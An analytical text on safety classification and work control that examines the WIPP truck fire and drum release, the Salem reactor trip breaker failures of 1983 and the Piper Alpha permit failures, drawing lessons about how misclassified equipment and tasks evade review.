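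The Department of Energy's *Hazard Screening Tools used to Support Graded Task Hazard Analysis* (2005), one of the standard's worked examples, describes how a team deactivating a plutonium processing plant screened its tasks. The team began with a checklist and later expanded it into a computer program.

| | Checklist | Computer program |
|---|---|---|
| Who used it | The responsible engineer and a safety analyst, for each major task | Self-directed work teams |
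| What it covered | The team's experience of the task, its complexity and the overall perceived risk | Separate screens for nuclear safety, industrial safety, industrial hygiene and radiological protection |
| What it decided | How detailed the hazard analysis should be | Which hazards and controls applied, whether safety professionals had to take part, and whether the task needed further analysis |

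One of the tasks was to move contaminated nitric acid from large tanks into tanker trucks. The checklist showed that the task was complex, that it combined chemical, radiological and physical hazards, and that nobody on the project had done it before. The acid had a concentration of 48% by weight and contained uranium, and a failure of the coupling equipment could have severely injured workers. Management decided the task needed a more detailed hazard analysis.

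This was an easy case because every answer supported the same conclusion. The checklist would have been less helpful for a dangerous task that the team had done many times, because familiarity counts towards a lighter analysis. "Perceived risk" is also a weak criterion for a hazard that nobody has recognised.

At the other end of the scale, the program asked only for a simple hazards checklist if the hazards were well known and the work was routine. The standard describes routine work as having "no permits required, such as cutting and welding". This probably means that a job needing a cutting or welding permit is not routine, since welding can start a fire, but it could also be read as giving cutting and welding as examples of routine work. A planner who read it that way would use only the checklist for a job that could start a fire.

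Replacing the checklist with a program also changed who classified the jobs. Work teams know things that an engineer in an office may not, such as which valve sticks. But they also want to get started, and the program used their answers to decide whether a safety professional joined the job. If a team wrongly answered that a hazard was absent, the job could go ahead without the extra analysis or the specialist who might have caught the mistake.

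The Department of Energy reports that injuries causing lost workdays fell significantly during the project, and it stresses that workers took part in the screening and heard the results in pre-job briefings. It gives no figures and no comparison with a similar plant. Deactivation removes hazards as it proceeds, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Lost workdays are also a poor measure of protection against a rare disaster, because most of the injuries behind them come from ordinary accidents like falls and strains. The result is encouraging for everyday safety, but it provides little evidence about whether the tools put the most dangerous tasks in the right class.

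### The salt truck and the waste vehicles

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), near Carlsbad, New Mexico, takes waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements from US defence programmes. Workers bury it 2,150 feet (655 metres) down, in rooms cut from a salt bed. Some stack waste in finished rooms while others mine the next ones. The site is both a working mine and a nuclear facility in the second-highest hazard category, and it must meet separate fire protection rules for each.

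On 5 February 2014, a truck carrying mined salt caught fire with 86 people underground. Everyone got out, but 13 needed treatment for smoke inhalation, six of them at a hospital. The Department of Energy's investigation board concluded in *Underground Salt Haul Truck Fire at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014) that hydraulic fluid or diesel fuel had touched a hot surface on the truck, most likely the catalytic converter.

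WIPP's safety analysis put the fire suppression systems on waste-handling vehicles in the safety class tier, the Department's highest. The salt truck did not handle waste, and over the years it lost several fire protections.

The site bought the truck in 1985 without a fire suppression system, and the contractor added an automatic one in about 1993. The system kept going off by accident, sometimes while the truck was parked with its engine off, so in October 2003 the contractor had it converted to manual operation. At about the same time, the site stopped using its underground vehicle wash because getting the dirty water to the surface was difficult. The manufacturer recommended washing the truck at least every two weeks, but workers cleaned it with compressed air instead. The manufacturer had also designed the hydraulic system for fire-resistant fluid, but the site used ordinary fluid.

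Some of these decisions had an understandable practical reason. Together they left a leaking truck with oil that nobody washed off, a more flammable fluid and a fire suppression system that the driver had to activate manually. The Department of Energy's board found that the site had made several decisions about the trucks' upkeep without sound engineering judgement and evaluation.

The vehicle's class probably made such decisions easier. On a waste-handling vehicle, the conversion to manual operation would have changed a system that the safety analysis relied on, so the contractor should have had to put it through the unreviewed safety question process. The salt truck had no similar label to prompt that review.

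Screening each repair separately did not help either. Between July 2004 and the fire, mechanics repaired 17 hydraulic leaks, three engine oil leaks and four fuel leaks on the truck. Two weeks before the fire, they replaced a hydraulic hose as expedited work. That hose may have had nothing to do with the accident, but someone screening a request to replace one hose has little reason to ask how much oil the earlier leaks left behind.

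Routine inspections should have caught the build-up. Mechanics serviced the truck on 20 January and recorded a satisfactory result. The board could not establish what condition the truck had been in before the fire, but it inspected an identical one. The driver's checklist for that second truck listed no deficiencies on the day of the fire, yet eight days later the board found active leaks and a puddle of hydraulic fluid three feet across. Some of the fluid could have leaked during those eight days, but the truck also had a significant build-up of oil, which probably took longer to form.

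Sorting vehicles by whether they carry waste is reasonable for preventing a release of radioactive material, but it is a poor guide to the fire danger for miners, because burning diesel and tyres give off the same smoke whatever the vehicle carries. The salt truck was therefore under-classified for fire. The sorting also left a gap in protection against the radioactive hazard, since the site had allowed a truck in this condition at the waste face, where workers were placing the waste. The board told the contractor and the Department's field office either to identify and control the risks from vehicles that did not carry waste or to treat both groups the same.

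### Other causes of the fire and the injuries

The board identified a root cause broader than classification. It found that the contractor and its predecessor had failed to recognise and reduce the hazard of an underground fire, including the build-up of oil and the decision to disable the automatic fire suppression. The board also listed ten contributing causes, which it defined as conditions that made the accident more likely or more serious but did not cause it on their own. Two of them refer to the difference between waste-handling and other vehicles, one in relation to maintenance and the other in relation to a split between what the board called nuclear and mine culture.

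Some of the other failings would have mattered whichever vehicle had burned. The site's fire hazard analysis did not cover the possibility that a vehicle's suppression system might fail to put out a fire, and it did not distinguish between manual and automatic systems. It also omitted where smoke would go if a fire started in the fresh-air tunnel. Even the safety class systems on the waste vehicles were not designed to withstand a single failure.

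An automatic suppression system might have discharged sooner, but it is unclear how much difference that would have made. The driver first tried a portable extinguisher, then turned on the manual system about two minutes after he saw flames. He could not tell whether it had worked. In 2005, somebody had used the manual system to put out an electrical fire on the same truck, and that success may have made the system seem adequate.

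The emergency response also contributed a good deal to the injuries. According to the Department of Energy's board, the driver had no hands-on training with an extinguisher, and he called maintenance before anyone told the control room. The control room operator sounded the evacuation alarm for about two seconds and forgot to turn on the strobe lights. A shift manager then had the ventilation changed, which sent smoke into areas where workers expected clean air. Some of them struggled to open or put on their emergency breathing devices. Investigators later tested 40 of the mine's telephones and found that 12 did not work.

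Outside reviewers had already warned about several of these weaknesses, including those in fire protection, maintenance and emergency management. The Department's local office had not made sure the contractor fixed them, and headquarters had not held the local office to account. Giving the salt truck a higher class would have made the fire less likely, but it would not have fixed the telephones or trained workers to use breathing devices.

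### The drum from Los Alamos

On the evening of 14 February, nine days after the fire, a drum of waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst in the repository. Some of the radioactive material reached the open air through an exhaust duct. The Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015) states that 21 people tested positive for low levels of internal contamination, and that traces of plutonium and americium were detectable offsite. Investigators concluded in the first phase of their investigation that the release above ground was preventable.

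The second phase, which investigators completed in 2015, dealt with the drum. The drum contained nitrate salts, which can make other materials burn fiercely. Before shipping such waste, workers at Los Alamos added an absorbent to soak up free liquid. Technical direction called for an inorganic absorbent, but a revision of the laboratory's procedure specified an organic one, and the workers used a cat litter made from wheat. The wheat acted as fuel, and the mixture heated up until the drum failed.

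The change of absorbent went through the laboratory's process for revising procedures, but the investigators found that this process was ineffective and that the laboratory had not adequately identified the hazards. They also faulted the Department's local offices for not ensuring a rigorous review. The laboratory therefore changed the absorbent without effectively checking whether it was compatible with the salts or matched the technical direction.

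This case is less clearly linked to classification than the truck case, because people can classify a change correctly and still review it badly. The failed review does not prove that anyone had graded the change as minor.

A general screening tool could still easily miss this kind of change. For the worker, little was different except the contents of the bag. Under the plutonium plant's first checklist, adding absorbent would probably have looked familiar and simple, and anyone who did not know the chemistry would have thought the risk was low. A specific question, such as whether the change brought a new material into contact with the waste, would have made review by a chemist more likely.

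The fire investigation also found a link between the two accidents. A door between the mine's construction and waste areas had to be shut before the ventilation could switch to filtration mode. The control room could not close the door remotely. Workers shut it by hand on the afternoon of 14 February, during the entries that followed the fire. The Department of Energy's board concluded that if the door had still been open when the drum burst that evening, the site could not have switched the ventilation to filtration mode.

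## Salem, 1983: a safety breaker maintained as ordinary equipment

The safety analysis for the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey classified the reactor trip breakers correctly, but in January 1983 the staff who wrote a work order for them marked the job as ordinary maintenance. In February, both breakers on one of Salem's two reactors failed to open when they received an automatic shutdown signal. They failed the same way three days later.

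### How a trip breaker stops a reactor

An emergency shutdown, called a trip or scram, drops control rods into the reactor core to stop the chain reaction. At Salem, electrically powered latches hold the rods up. The current for the latches passes through two trip breakers in series, so opening either one cuts the power and lets the rods fall by gravity.

Dircks (1983) sent the NRC's commissioners *Salem Restart Evaluation*, their staff's account of the failures and of how the breakers work. Typically, four instrument channels measure each important condition in the plant. If two of the four readings pass a set limit, logic circuits send a trip signal. Each of the two breakers has its own set of logic circuits.

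Inside a breaker, a strong spring pushes towards the open position and a latch holds the breaker shut. Either of two devices can release the latch. The undervoltage trip attachment contains an electromagnet that holds back a small spring while current flows. When the trip signal cuts the current, the small spring moves a lever, which lifts a bar and frees the latch. The shunt trip attachment frees the latch when it receives current. It is mechanically simpler and has more force to spare.

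Salem's automatic trip signal operated only the undervoltage attachment, while the manual switch in the control room operated both trip devices. The plant had two breakers for redundancy, but an automatic trip depended on the same kind of attachment in each, and the same department maintained both breakers.

### The failures of 22 and 25 February

On 22 February, Unit 1 lost part of its electrical supply during a transfer between power sources. This disabled the control of feedwater to the steam generators, the vessels in which heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine, and their water level fell. The operators took about 20 seconds to assess the situation and decide to shut down the reactor manually. At about the same moment, the water level fell low enough for the automatic system to send its own shutdown signal. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the manual switch,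 put it back on and shut down the reactor.

Neither breaker had responded to the automatic signal, but nobody at the plant noticed. An operator had tripped the reactor manually, so the outcome looked normal. According to the NRC, the plant's investigations concentrated on the manual trip and related events. Emergency cooling water had started automatically, a coolant pump had stopped for no apparent reason and two pressure relief valves had opened.

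The operators had also cleared the alarm panel that shows what first set off the trip signal, without recording what it displayed. The computer's sequence-of-events printout showed the failure, but Salem had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip, and the plant restarted.

On 25 February, Unit 1 was starting up and had reached 12% power when the water level in a steam generator again fell too low. The automatic system signalled a trip, but both breakers stayed closed. The operators did not recognise the signal. They checked their instruments and shut down the reactor by hand, 25 seconds after the signal according to the *Licensee Event Report* (1983) that the plant's owner filed with the NRC. They took about half an hour to realise that the automatic system had failed. When NRC staff interviewed them later, they could not say whether a red light on the status panel meant that the system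 had demanded a trip or that the breakers had opened.

The NRC issued *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) the same day to alert other plants with pressurised water reactors. On 26 February, questions from an NRC team led the plant's staff to recheck the earlier printout, and they found the first failure.

The danger was greater than the outcome suggests. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, a reactor that fails to trip could rupture its cooling system or distort the valves of its emergency cooling system, and the core could then melt. In the most severe case the NRC staff considered, operators could keep pressure within design limits, even with the reactor still running, by tripping the turbine within about 90 seconds of losing feedwater. That is enough time for operators who know what has happened, but before the failures one Salem operator had doubted whether the turbine step in the emergency procedure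 was appropriate.

The NRC fined the owner $850,000. *Fission Stories #106*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, describes this as the largest fine the agency had imposed up to then.

### Where the classification went wrong

Nobody disputed the breakers' importance. Salem's safety analysis report included them, with their undervoltage attachments, in the reactor trip system. The plant's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, agreed within days of the second failure that the breakers were safety-related.

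Maintenance planners, however, used another document, the Master Equipment List, to decide whether a job needed quality assurance. It was supposed to mark every item in the plant as safety-related or not. The engineering department had compiled it from engineering documents and a list dating from the plant's construction, and issued it in July 1981 as a reference document. Because it was not a controlled document, nobody had to verify that it was complete or keep it up to date. The trip breakers were missing from it. Some staff did not know how to use the list, and maintenance workers occasionally went back to the construction list it had replaced.

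Salem's rule for missing items was to ask the engineering department for their class. This default was reasonably strict, but it worked only if the person writing the order followed it.

On 6 January 1983, one breaker on Salem's Unit 2 failed to open during a trip. The owner blamed dirt and corrosion and had the Unit 1 breakers serviced as well. The maintenance staff who prepared the work orders did not consult the engineering department. They marked the job as not safety-related and not requiring quality assurance review. Dircks does not identify an individual who made the decision.

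The omission from the list led the preparers to under-classify the work order. The quality assurance department reviewed orders marked safety-related, so marking the job as ordinary work exempted it from a review that might have questioned the classification. The department did not check whether other orders should have been marked safety-related, and the maintenance department had no independent review of its own, so nothing in the process would have caught the mistake.

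The gap in the list only partly explains this, because the NRC found that every other work order for the trip breakers was correctly marked safety-related. Those orders presumably included the one for a Unit 2 breaker repair in August 1982, when the list was already in use. Other planners evidently knew what the breakers were for, or asked someone who did.

Purchasing errors began before the list came out. On 1 June 1981, staff assigned the wrong class to an order for a spare trip breaker, without the required review or quality requirements. In September 1982 they changed the class to an even less appropriate one, again without review. All later purchases of parts for the breakers repeated the original mistake. One of those parts, a coil, may have been installed in the Unit 2 breaker in August 1982. A work order could therefore be flagged correctly even if the technician fitted a part that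 had been misclassified.

### The controls missing in January

The wrong mark on the January orders removed some protections, but others had never existed for these breakers under any class.

| Control | State in January 1983 | Effect of a correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance review of the work order | None | Would have made it compulsory |
| Test before return to service | Left to the order's preparer or the maintenance staff | Would have required a surveillance test |
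| Written maintenance procedure | None existed | Would not have supplied one |
| Manufacturer's instructions | The owner was unaware of them | Would not have supplied them |
| Preventive maintenance | None since installation | Would not have made up for the missed years |

Westinghouse, which made the breakers, had published maintenance advice for them in a bulletin and a follow-up letter in 1974. The letter suggested starting with lubrication every six months. The NRC's contractor, Franklin Research Center, concluded that apparently nobody had lubricated the undervoltage attachments between their manufacture in about 1972 and January 1983. Workers then used a lubricant that Westinghouse did not recommend.

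A Westinghouse representative supervised the January work, but accounts of it conflict. Franklin's investigators understood that workers had sprayed a product called CRC 2-26 on the attachments of all four Unit 1 breakers, the two main ones and the two that bypass them during tests. The Westinghouse technician's report described work on only one breaker, with a different lubricant for which Franklin could not find a supplier. The detailed records normally required for safety-related work might have settled the question.

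### Why the attachments stuck

Friction made the latch in the failed attachments either stick or release with too little force to lift the breaker's trip bar.

The failed attachments were poor evidence. Soon after the second failure, workers lubricated all but one of them, and nobody could make those fail again. The last one was later damaged, so Franklin relied heavily on an attachment from Unit 2. Its latch surfaces were rough and had worn a groove in a spring. It should have released when the voltage fell to between 30% and 60% of normal, but it did not release until 26%. Someone had slackened an adjusting spring after installation, possibly to prevent unwanted openings of the breaker. When the investigators retightened the spring, the attachment released at 54%.

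The parties disagreed about the cause. The owner blamed poor lubrication. Westinghouse ruled out its own design and manufacturing and listed several possible causes, such as dirt and misadjustment, which it grouped as maintenance problems. In late March, the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) gave wear from frequent use as the most probable cause. By the April evaluation, the staff had concluded that the cause was excessive wear, accelerated by a lack of lubrication and improper maintenance.

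These explanations overlap. Franklin's lead investigator estimated that in ordinary industry an attachment like this would operate perhaps 20 or 30 times in its life, whereas at Salem it operated about 50 times a year. Some of that use came from testing, since the plant tripped each main breaker with the undervoltage attachment every two months. The plant also tripped the breakers weekly with the shunt device, and those trips may have jarred the undervoltage latch. Because of the extra wear, the NRC staff later rejected a proposal to continue the weekly tests.

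Westinghouse may also share some of the blame. Franklin found differences between supposedly identical attachments, and Westinghouse had begun smoothing the latch surfaces by hand only in 1973. It had set no numerical standard for how much force an attachment should deliver. An NRC official says in the agency's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983) that nobody had tested breakers of this make over a full working life.

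The breakers stayed shut because of friction that nobody had dealt with earlier. The NRC staff traced the events mainly to two management failings. Managers and supervisors did not seem determined to make employees follow procedures, and corporate management gave too little weight to safety when it set policy and priorities. The NRC staff judged the written programmes to be basically sound. The January orders fit the first failing, since the rule to ask engineering already existed.

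### Generic Letter 83-28

The NRC also set up a task force to work out what Salem meant for other plants. It published its findings in NUREG-1000, whose first volume appeared in April 1983 and second in August. On 8 July 1983 the agency issued Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*. (ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip.) Owners of operating reactors and applicants for operating licences had 120 days to report under oath how far they already complied and how they planned to correct any shortfall. An owner could decline to carry out an item but had to give a safety justification.

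The letter covered four areas: reviews after a trip, equipment classification and information from manufacturers, testing after maintenance, and the reliability of the trip system. On classification, owners had to confirm that the documents, procedures and information-handling systems controlling safety-related work identified every component needed to trip the reactor as safety-related. According to the NRC's summary, that work included maintenance, work orders and replacement parts.

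Salem's safety analysis report already classified the breakers correctly, so requiring correct classification alone would have achieved little there. The new requirement addressed what had gone wrong by also requiring the class to appear in the records that planners and buyers used. The NRC gave this item the highest priority for trip components. For all other safety-related equipment, it set a medium priority and gave owners longer to describe their classification programmes.

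Owners also had to keep manufacturers' information complete and current for the life of the plant, and to cite or include it in the plant's own instructions. After maintenance, they had to test that equipment could perform its safety function before returning it to service. They also had to identify any existing test requirement that could be shown to reduce safety, which was sensible given the wear at Salem.

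In 1990 the NRC softened part of this with Generic Letter 90-03, whose title describes a "relaxation" of the staff's position on dealing with manufacturers. According to the NRC's summary, the letter clarified the requirements for safety-related equipment generally.

The NRC also needed to improve its own follow-up. It had warned plants about closely related breaker problems in bulletins in 1977 and 1979 and a circular in 1981. After Salem, the task force's plan called for NRC staff to review plants' replies to bulletins promptly and, where appropriate, make the requested actions binding.

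### How the NRC checked Salem's corrections

An owner could answer the classification items largely by describing its programme. Salem had faced a more thorough check a few months earlier, before the NRC allowed Unit 1 to restart. A description alone would have been weak evidence at Salem, because its written rules had already covered what planners should do with an unlisted item.

As its first step, the owner reissued the Master Equipment List on 12 March 1983 with a new list of systems and a new rule for work orders. Planners now had to classify each job by the system as a whole, regardless of the individual component's class. A breaker missing from the component list would therefore still get the right flag, as long as the reactor trip system was on the systems list.

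The NRC required the owner to verify the list for the most important systems, including emergency cooling and reactor protection. The owner's staff checked that each component on the latest plant drawings was on the list. Checking only the existing entries could not have revealed that the breakers were missing. NRC staff then compared the new systems list with the quality assurance manual and found some discrepancies, which the owner corrected. The NRC staff also sampled the component entries for the most important systems and found no errors.

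The owner's quality assurance staff next reviewed about 15,670 work orders that planners had marked as not safety-related since the list came out. They sent about 4,100 to engineering for a decision, and the review led to deficiency reports on 873. NRC staff reviewed about 300 of the reports and their work orders, concentrating on the most important systems.

Most of the 873 orders were misclassified only under the new rule. Some covered minor work on chart recorders, which were part of a safety-related control console but had no safety function themselves. The owner counted 35 orders that planners had misclassified under the old rules and another 132 items that lacked documentation. The new rule made omissions less likely but also over-classified a good deal of minor work.

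Thirty-five errors in 15,670 orders is about 0.2%. For a system of flagged checks, the share of safety-related jobs that lost their flag matters more, but calculating it also requires the number of jobs that planners flagged correctly, which the evaluation does not give. A low error count is also little reassurance when one of the errors involves the trip breakers.

The owner's similar review of 2,707 purchase orders found about 325 that had a discrepancy or needed clarification. These led to 14 deficiency reports, none of them serious. The NRC staff concluded that the breakers' misclassification was an isolated incident. That is fair as to the consequences, since the staff found no other significant effect on safety, but less convincing as to how people worked, because buyers had repeated the wrong class for breaker parts for well over a year.

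Finally, the owner required a quality assurance inspector to review and stamp every order marked as not safety-related before work began. This closed the most important gap from January, when no second person had checked the decision to leave the job unflagged.

### Whether a correct flag would have prevented the failures

The breaker orders that planners had flagged correctly are the best evidence that it would not. Despite those flags, Salem had no maintenance procedure for the breakers, did no preventive maintenance on them and did not know of the manufacturer's advice. A correct flag in January would have sent the order to a quality assurance reviewer, who might have asked which procedure the workers would follow and discovered that there was none. But the earlier flagged orders had evidently not led anyone to write one.

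The flag would also have required a test, though one test might easily have missed the fault. Both breakers opened properly during trips on 20 February, two days before they first failed. Suppose a sticking breaker fails to open once in every ten attempts. A single test would miss the fault 90% of the time, and a series of ten would still miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). After the failures, the NRC staff required ten trips for each new attachment, half an hour apart, with no failures.

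By Franklin's reading, Salem's first proposed test programme would have tolerated two failures in 100 trips. Franklin calculated that if the two breakers failed independently, both would fail together once in 2,500 trips (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004). At 50 trips a year, that is once in 50 years, which Franklin called totally unacceptable. Even this figure was optimistic for Salem's breakers, because both had gone years without lubrication and their failures were therefore unlikely to be independent.

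A correct flag on the January orders would therefore have made the failures somewhat less likely but probably would not have prevented them. Salem would have had a much better chance of avoiding them if the flag had led to a written procedure based on Westinghouse's advice and workers had followed it for years before 1983.

In Generic Letter 83-28, the NRC required Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants to connect the breakers' shunt devices to the automatic signal as well as the manual switch. This change would probably have let the Salem breakers open automatically despite the bad maintenance. On both days the breakers opened when an operator used the manual switch. The undervoltage attachments had already failed to respond, so the shunt devices almost certainly opened the breakers. Owners also had to treat the shunt devices as safety-related, so planners and buyers had to classify them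 correctly too.

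## Piper Alpha, 1988: two permits for one pump

The paperwork that could have prevented the accident on the Piper Alpha oil platform, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, was in the wrong place. On 6 July 1988 the day shift took out one permit for work on a pump and another for work on its relief valve. That evening the night shift signed off the pump's permit so that they could start the pump, apparently without knowing that the valve was missing. The explosion at about 22:00 and the fires that followed killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two members of a rescue boat's crew.

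### What a permit to work authorises

A work order describes a job, and a permit to work allows particular people to start it at a stated place and time, with stated precautions. Platform staff issue permits from a central point so that one operation does not conflict with other work in progress (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). For example, a supervisor can refuse a permit for welding while another team is opening a gas line nearby, even if nothing is wrong with the welding job itself.

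For a pump repair, the permit normally covers the whole period from shutdown to restart. Operators isolate the pump by cutting its power and closing its valves, and record what they have isolated. An operator then signs the permit over to the maintenance team. If the team stops for the night, its supervisor suspends the permit and the pump should stay isolated. When the work is complete, the supervisor signs to say so, and an operator inspects the site and accepts the pump back. No one should remove the isolations before then. An open permit therefore lets the maintenance team work and bars operators from running the pump.

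Some jobs need a special permit because ordinary precautions do not cover their hazards. Welding can ignite gas, so a "hot work" permit usually requires a gas test first. A permit to enter a tank usually requires a check that the air is safe to breathe and a rescue plan. The type of permit works as a flag, much like the result of job screening at the US Energy Department's sites.

### The day shift's work on pump A

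Piper Alpha separated a light liquid called condensate, mostly propane, from its gas. Two parallel pumps, A and B, injected the condensate into the oil export pipeline, with one running and the other on standby. Each had a relief valve to release excess pressure.

On 6 July pump A was out of service. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Process Safety Thirty Years After Piper Alpha Disaster* lists two jobs planned for it, preventive maintenance and a coupling repair. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*, reports that the public inquiry spent much time on which job the pump had been shut down for, because some staff would have isolated it differently for each. He worked for the consultants who investigated the disaster for the Crown, and he wrote before the inquiry published its findings. The Crown believed that staff had probably isolated the pump electrically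 and mechanically but had not inserted a spade, a solid plate that blocks the pipe.

The relief valve, PSV-504, was the last on the platform due for recertification, and staff decided to do it while pump A was stopped. Workers removed the valve early in the afternoon under a separate permit. They would normally have closed the open pipe ends with blind flanges, metal plates bolted over the opening. Macleod and Richardson (2018) write in *Piper Alpha* that workers almost certainly fitted a blind flange but nobody tested it for leaks or under pressure.

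The valve passed its recertification too late for the fitters to put it back that day. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of the inquiry's report, the maintenance staff decided to finish the next day instead of working overtime. The supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators the status of the job. At the shift handover people discussed the pump but not the valve, and nobody had recorded the valve in the control room log or the maintenance log.

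The platform's procedure should have prevented this by requiring maintenance and operations staff to inspect the site together and sign the permit. But maintenance supervisors returned permits at the end of the shift, when the operators were busy with their own handover, and had got used to leaving them on a desk. Operators who hadn't spoken to the supervisor had nothing about the valve to write in their log or pass on to the night shift, so the log and the handover were not independent safeguards.

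### The night shift's decision

Pump B stopped at about 21:45 and would not restart. Liquid was building up in the gas separation system and, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha Incident Summary*, would eventually have shut down the whole platform. The night shift knew that the day shift had taken pump A out of service, but they believed the maintenance had not begun. Macleod and Richardson accept that, given this belief, it was not unreasonable to consider using pump A.

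A production supervisor came into the control room, collected pump A's permit and signed it off. The maintenance supervisor signed it a little later. They followed at least the outline of the procedure, since they signed the permit before returning the pump to service.

To restart pump A, someone only had to restore its power, reconnect the air supply to its valves and open them from a panel beside the pump. Nobody had locked the valves shut. The gap where PSV-504 had been removed was one floor up, about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres to the side, so someone at the panel would not readily have seen it.

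Gas alarms went off and compressors tripped shortly before the explosion. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that the most likely cause was a leak of condensate through a loose blind flange where the valve had been. A leak of as little as 30 kilograms over 30 seconds would have been enough to cause the explosion.

### What the evidence supports

Most of the platform sank, nobody recovered the equipment for examination, and nobody who saw the gas cloud in the compression module survived. Some parts of this account therefore rest on much stronger evidence than others.

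| Part of the account | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The two jobs had separate permits | Well supported | Witnesses, and a copy of the valve permit from the accommodation module |
| Pump B stopped and two supervisors signed off pump A's permit | Well supported | Survivors' evidence |
| The night shift did not know that the valve was missing | Inferred | Accounts of the handover, the lack of log entries and the decision to use pump A |
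| Someone put pump A under pressure | Inferred | The signed permit and activity near the pumps just before the explosion |
| Condensate escaped through a loose flange | Inferred | The best fit among several possible causes |

The inquiry considered other causes. Liquid might have entered a compressor and wrecked it, but the Crown thought the evidence ruled this out. Hydrates, ice-like solids that form when water and gas mix under pressure, might also have stopped pump B and then blocked the piping beyond its relief valve, so that the valve burst when operators tried to restart the pump. Methanol suppresses hydrates, and a leak on another pump had roughly halved the supply to one valve that afternoon. The Crown called this theory technically feasible but thought the survivors' evidence pointed against it. If hydrates did cause the first explosion, the permits for pump A had nothing to do with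 it.

Another possibility was that condensate and air ignited spontaneously inside the relief line and dislodged a flange that the fitter had tightened properly. This would clear the fitter, but the night shift would still have started a pump without its relief valve.

The Herald's *Hero and colleague take the rap for explosions which left 167 dead* reports a civil judgment made more than nine years after the disaster. Lord Caplan blamed the lead production operator for pressurising the pump and a contractor's valve fitter for leaving the flange loose, but acknowledged that the evidence was incomplete. Both men had died on the platform. The Herald also reported that, at the earlier inquiry, counsel for Occidental, which ran the platform, had conceded that there was no direct evidence of how the fitter did the work.

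Lord Caplan had not seen Cullen's report and had heard some different witnesses, so his agreement with Cullen on the physical cause lends that finding some support. His view that the operator should have known about the valve is harder to weigh, because a person can be at fault for not finding out something that the records obscured.

### Where the valve permit was

According to Sylvester-Evans, staff normally kept permits in use in control room pigeonholes arranged by location. The pump was on the level 68 feet above the sea, and its relief valve was on the floor above, in Module C, so their permits belonged in different pigeonholes. Staff filed suspended permits in the safety office under the contractor's name.

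Macleod and Richardson say that the safety office filed permits by trade, and treat the lack of filing by location as part of the problem. But filing by location would also have separated these two permits. An operator who wanted to run pump A would have found only the pump's own permit unless they also thought of the relief valve and looked under Module C or the valve contractor's name.

Accounts differ on where the pump's permit was that evening. Macleod and Richardson imply that it was in the safety office with the other suspended permits, while the Center for Chemical Process Safety thinks one permit was probably in the control room and the other in the safety office. The second account better fits the evidence that a supervisor collected the pump's permit in the control room.

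A record showed that the valve was out, and anyone who read it and knew the piping could have worked out that pump A must not run. This amounted roughly to a correct restriction, but it was not attached to the equipment the night shift wanted to use. At Salem, planners had marked the breaker job as ordinary maintenance. The day shift's record on Piper Alpha may have been accurate, but the night shift had no practical way of finding it.

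A note on the pump's permit referring to the valve's permit would have had a good chance of working, because two supervisors handled the pump's permit minutes before the explosion. A separate lock on the pump for each job would have been a stronger safeguard, because the valve team's lock would have stayed on until they had refitted the valve, regardless of which permits the supervisors had read.

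Better cross-referencing might not have been enough, mainly because people on Piper Alpha often didn't follow the permit procedure. Signatures and gas test results were often missing, and operators often closed or suspended permits without inspecting the site. Cullen's report, as the Center for Chemical Process Safety quotes it, concluded that the procedure was "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded". People who left out gas test results might have left out a cross-reference too. Cullen's inquiry also found that the procedure was inadequate, that staff had too little training in it and that nobody monitored it.

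Occidental had been warned about its permit system. In September 1987 a contract rigger died on Piper Alpha in an accident that exposed weaknesses in the permits and handovers. The company later pleaded guilty but did not substantively improve the permit system. A senior maintenance technician also raised concerns about permits at a headquarters meeting in 1988. The lead safety operator, who monitored the system, reported no problems, and managers took this as a sign that all was well.

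### The restriction on the fire pumps

Another restriction on Piper Alpha was set on the equipment itself but applied far too widely. Staff switched the fire pumps from automatic to manual when divers were in the water, so that a pump could not start unexpectedly and draw a diver towards its inlet. Diving was so frequent that the pumps were on manual most of the time. Other platforms made the switch only when divers were working close to the inlets, and a 1983 audit had recommended that Piper Alpha end its practice.

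After the explosion, smoke and fire prevented anyone from reaching the pumps to start them. Macleod and Richardson think water from the pumps might have cooled the gas pipelines enough to delay the first rupture, which came about 20 minutes after the explosion and made the disaster far worse. The benefit is uncertain because tests in May had found that about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-affected module were blocked.

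The permit failure probably caused the first leak, but it does not explain why so many people died. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms fed the fires, and at least 81 people died in the accommodation block, where many were waiting for instructions that never came.

### Safety-critical elements

Cullen's report appeared in November 1990. It made 106 recommendations (The Press and Journal, *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*). The British government immediately accepted his conclusions and recommendations, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). The central change was the safety case, a document in which an installation's operator must show that it has identified the major accident hazards and controls them.

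The regulations that grew out of this also require a list of safety-critical elements. These are the parts of an installation, including computer programs, whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. An independent, competent person comments on the list and then checks, under a written scheme, that the elements are suitable and in good condition. Commenting on the list helps guard against omissions like that of the trip breakers at Salem. Regulations made in 2015 widened the category to include elements critical to the environment.

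PSV-504 would almost certainly qualify, since it protected a pump full of flammable liquid from overpressure. But this class would have done little to help the night shift. Staff already took the valve's condition seriously, which is why the fitters had removed it for recertification, and a list of critical equipment does not show which items are in the workshop today. The list governs how well the operator maintains a valve over the years, but the operator still needs permits, locks and handovers to keep the pump off for a night while the valve is away.

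### Screening safety-critical tasks

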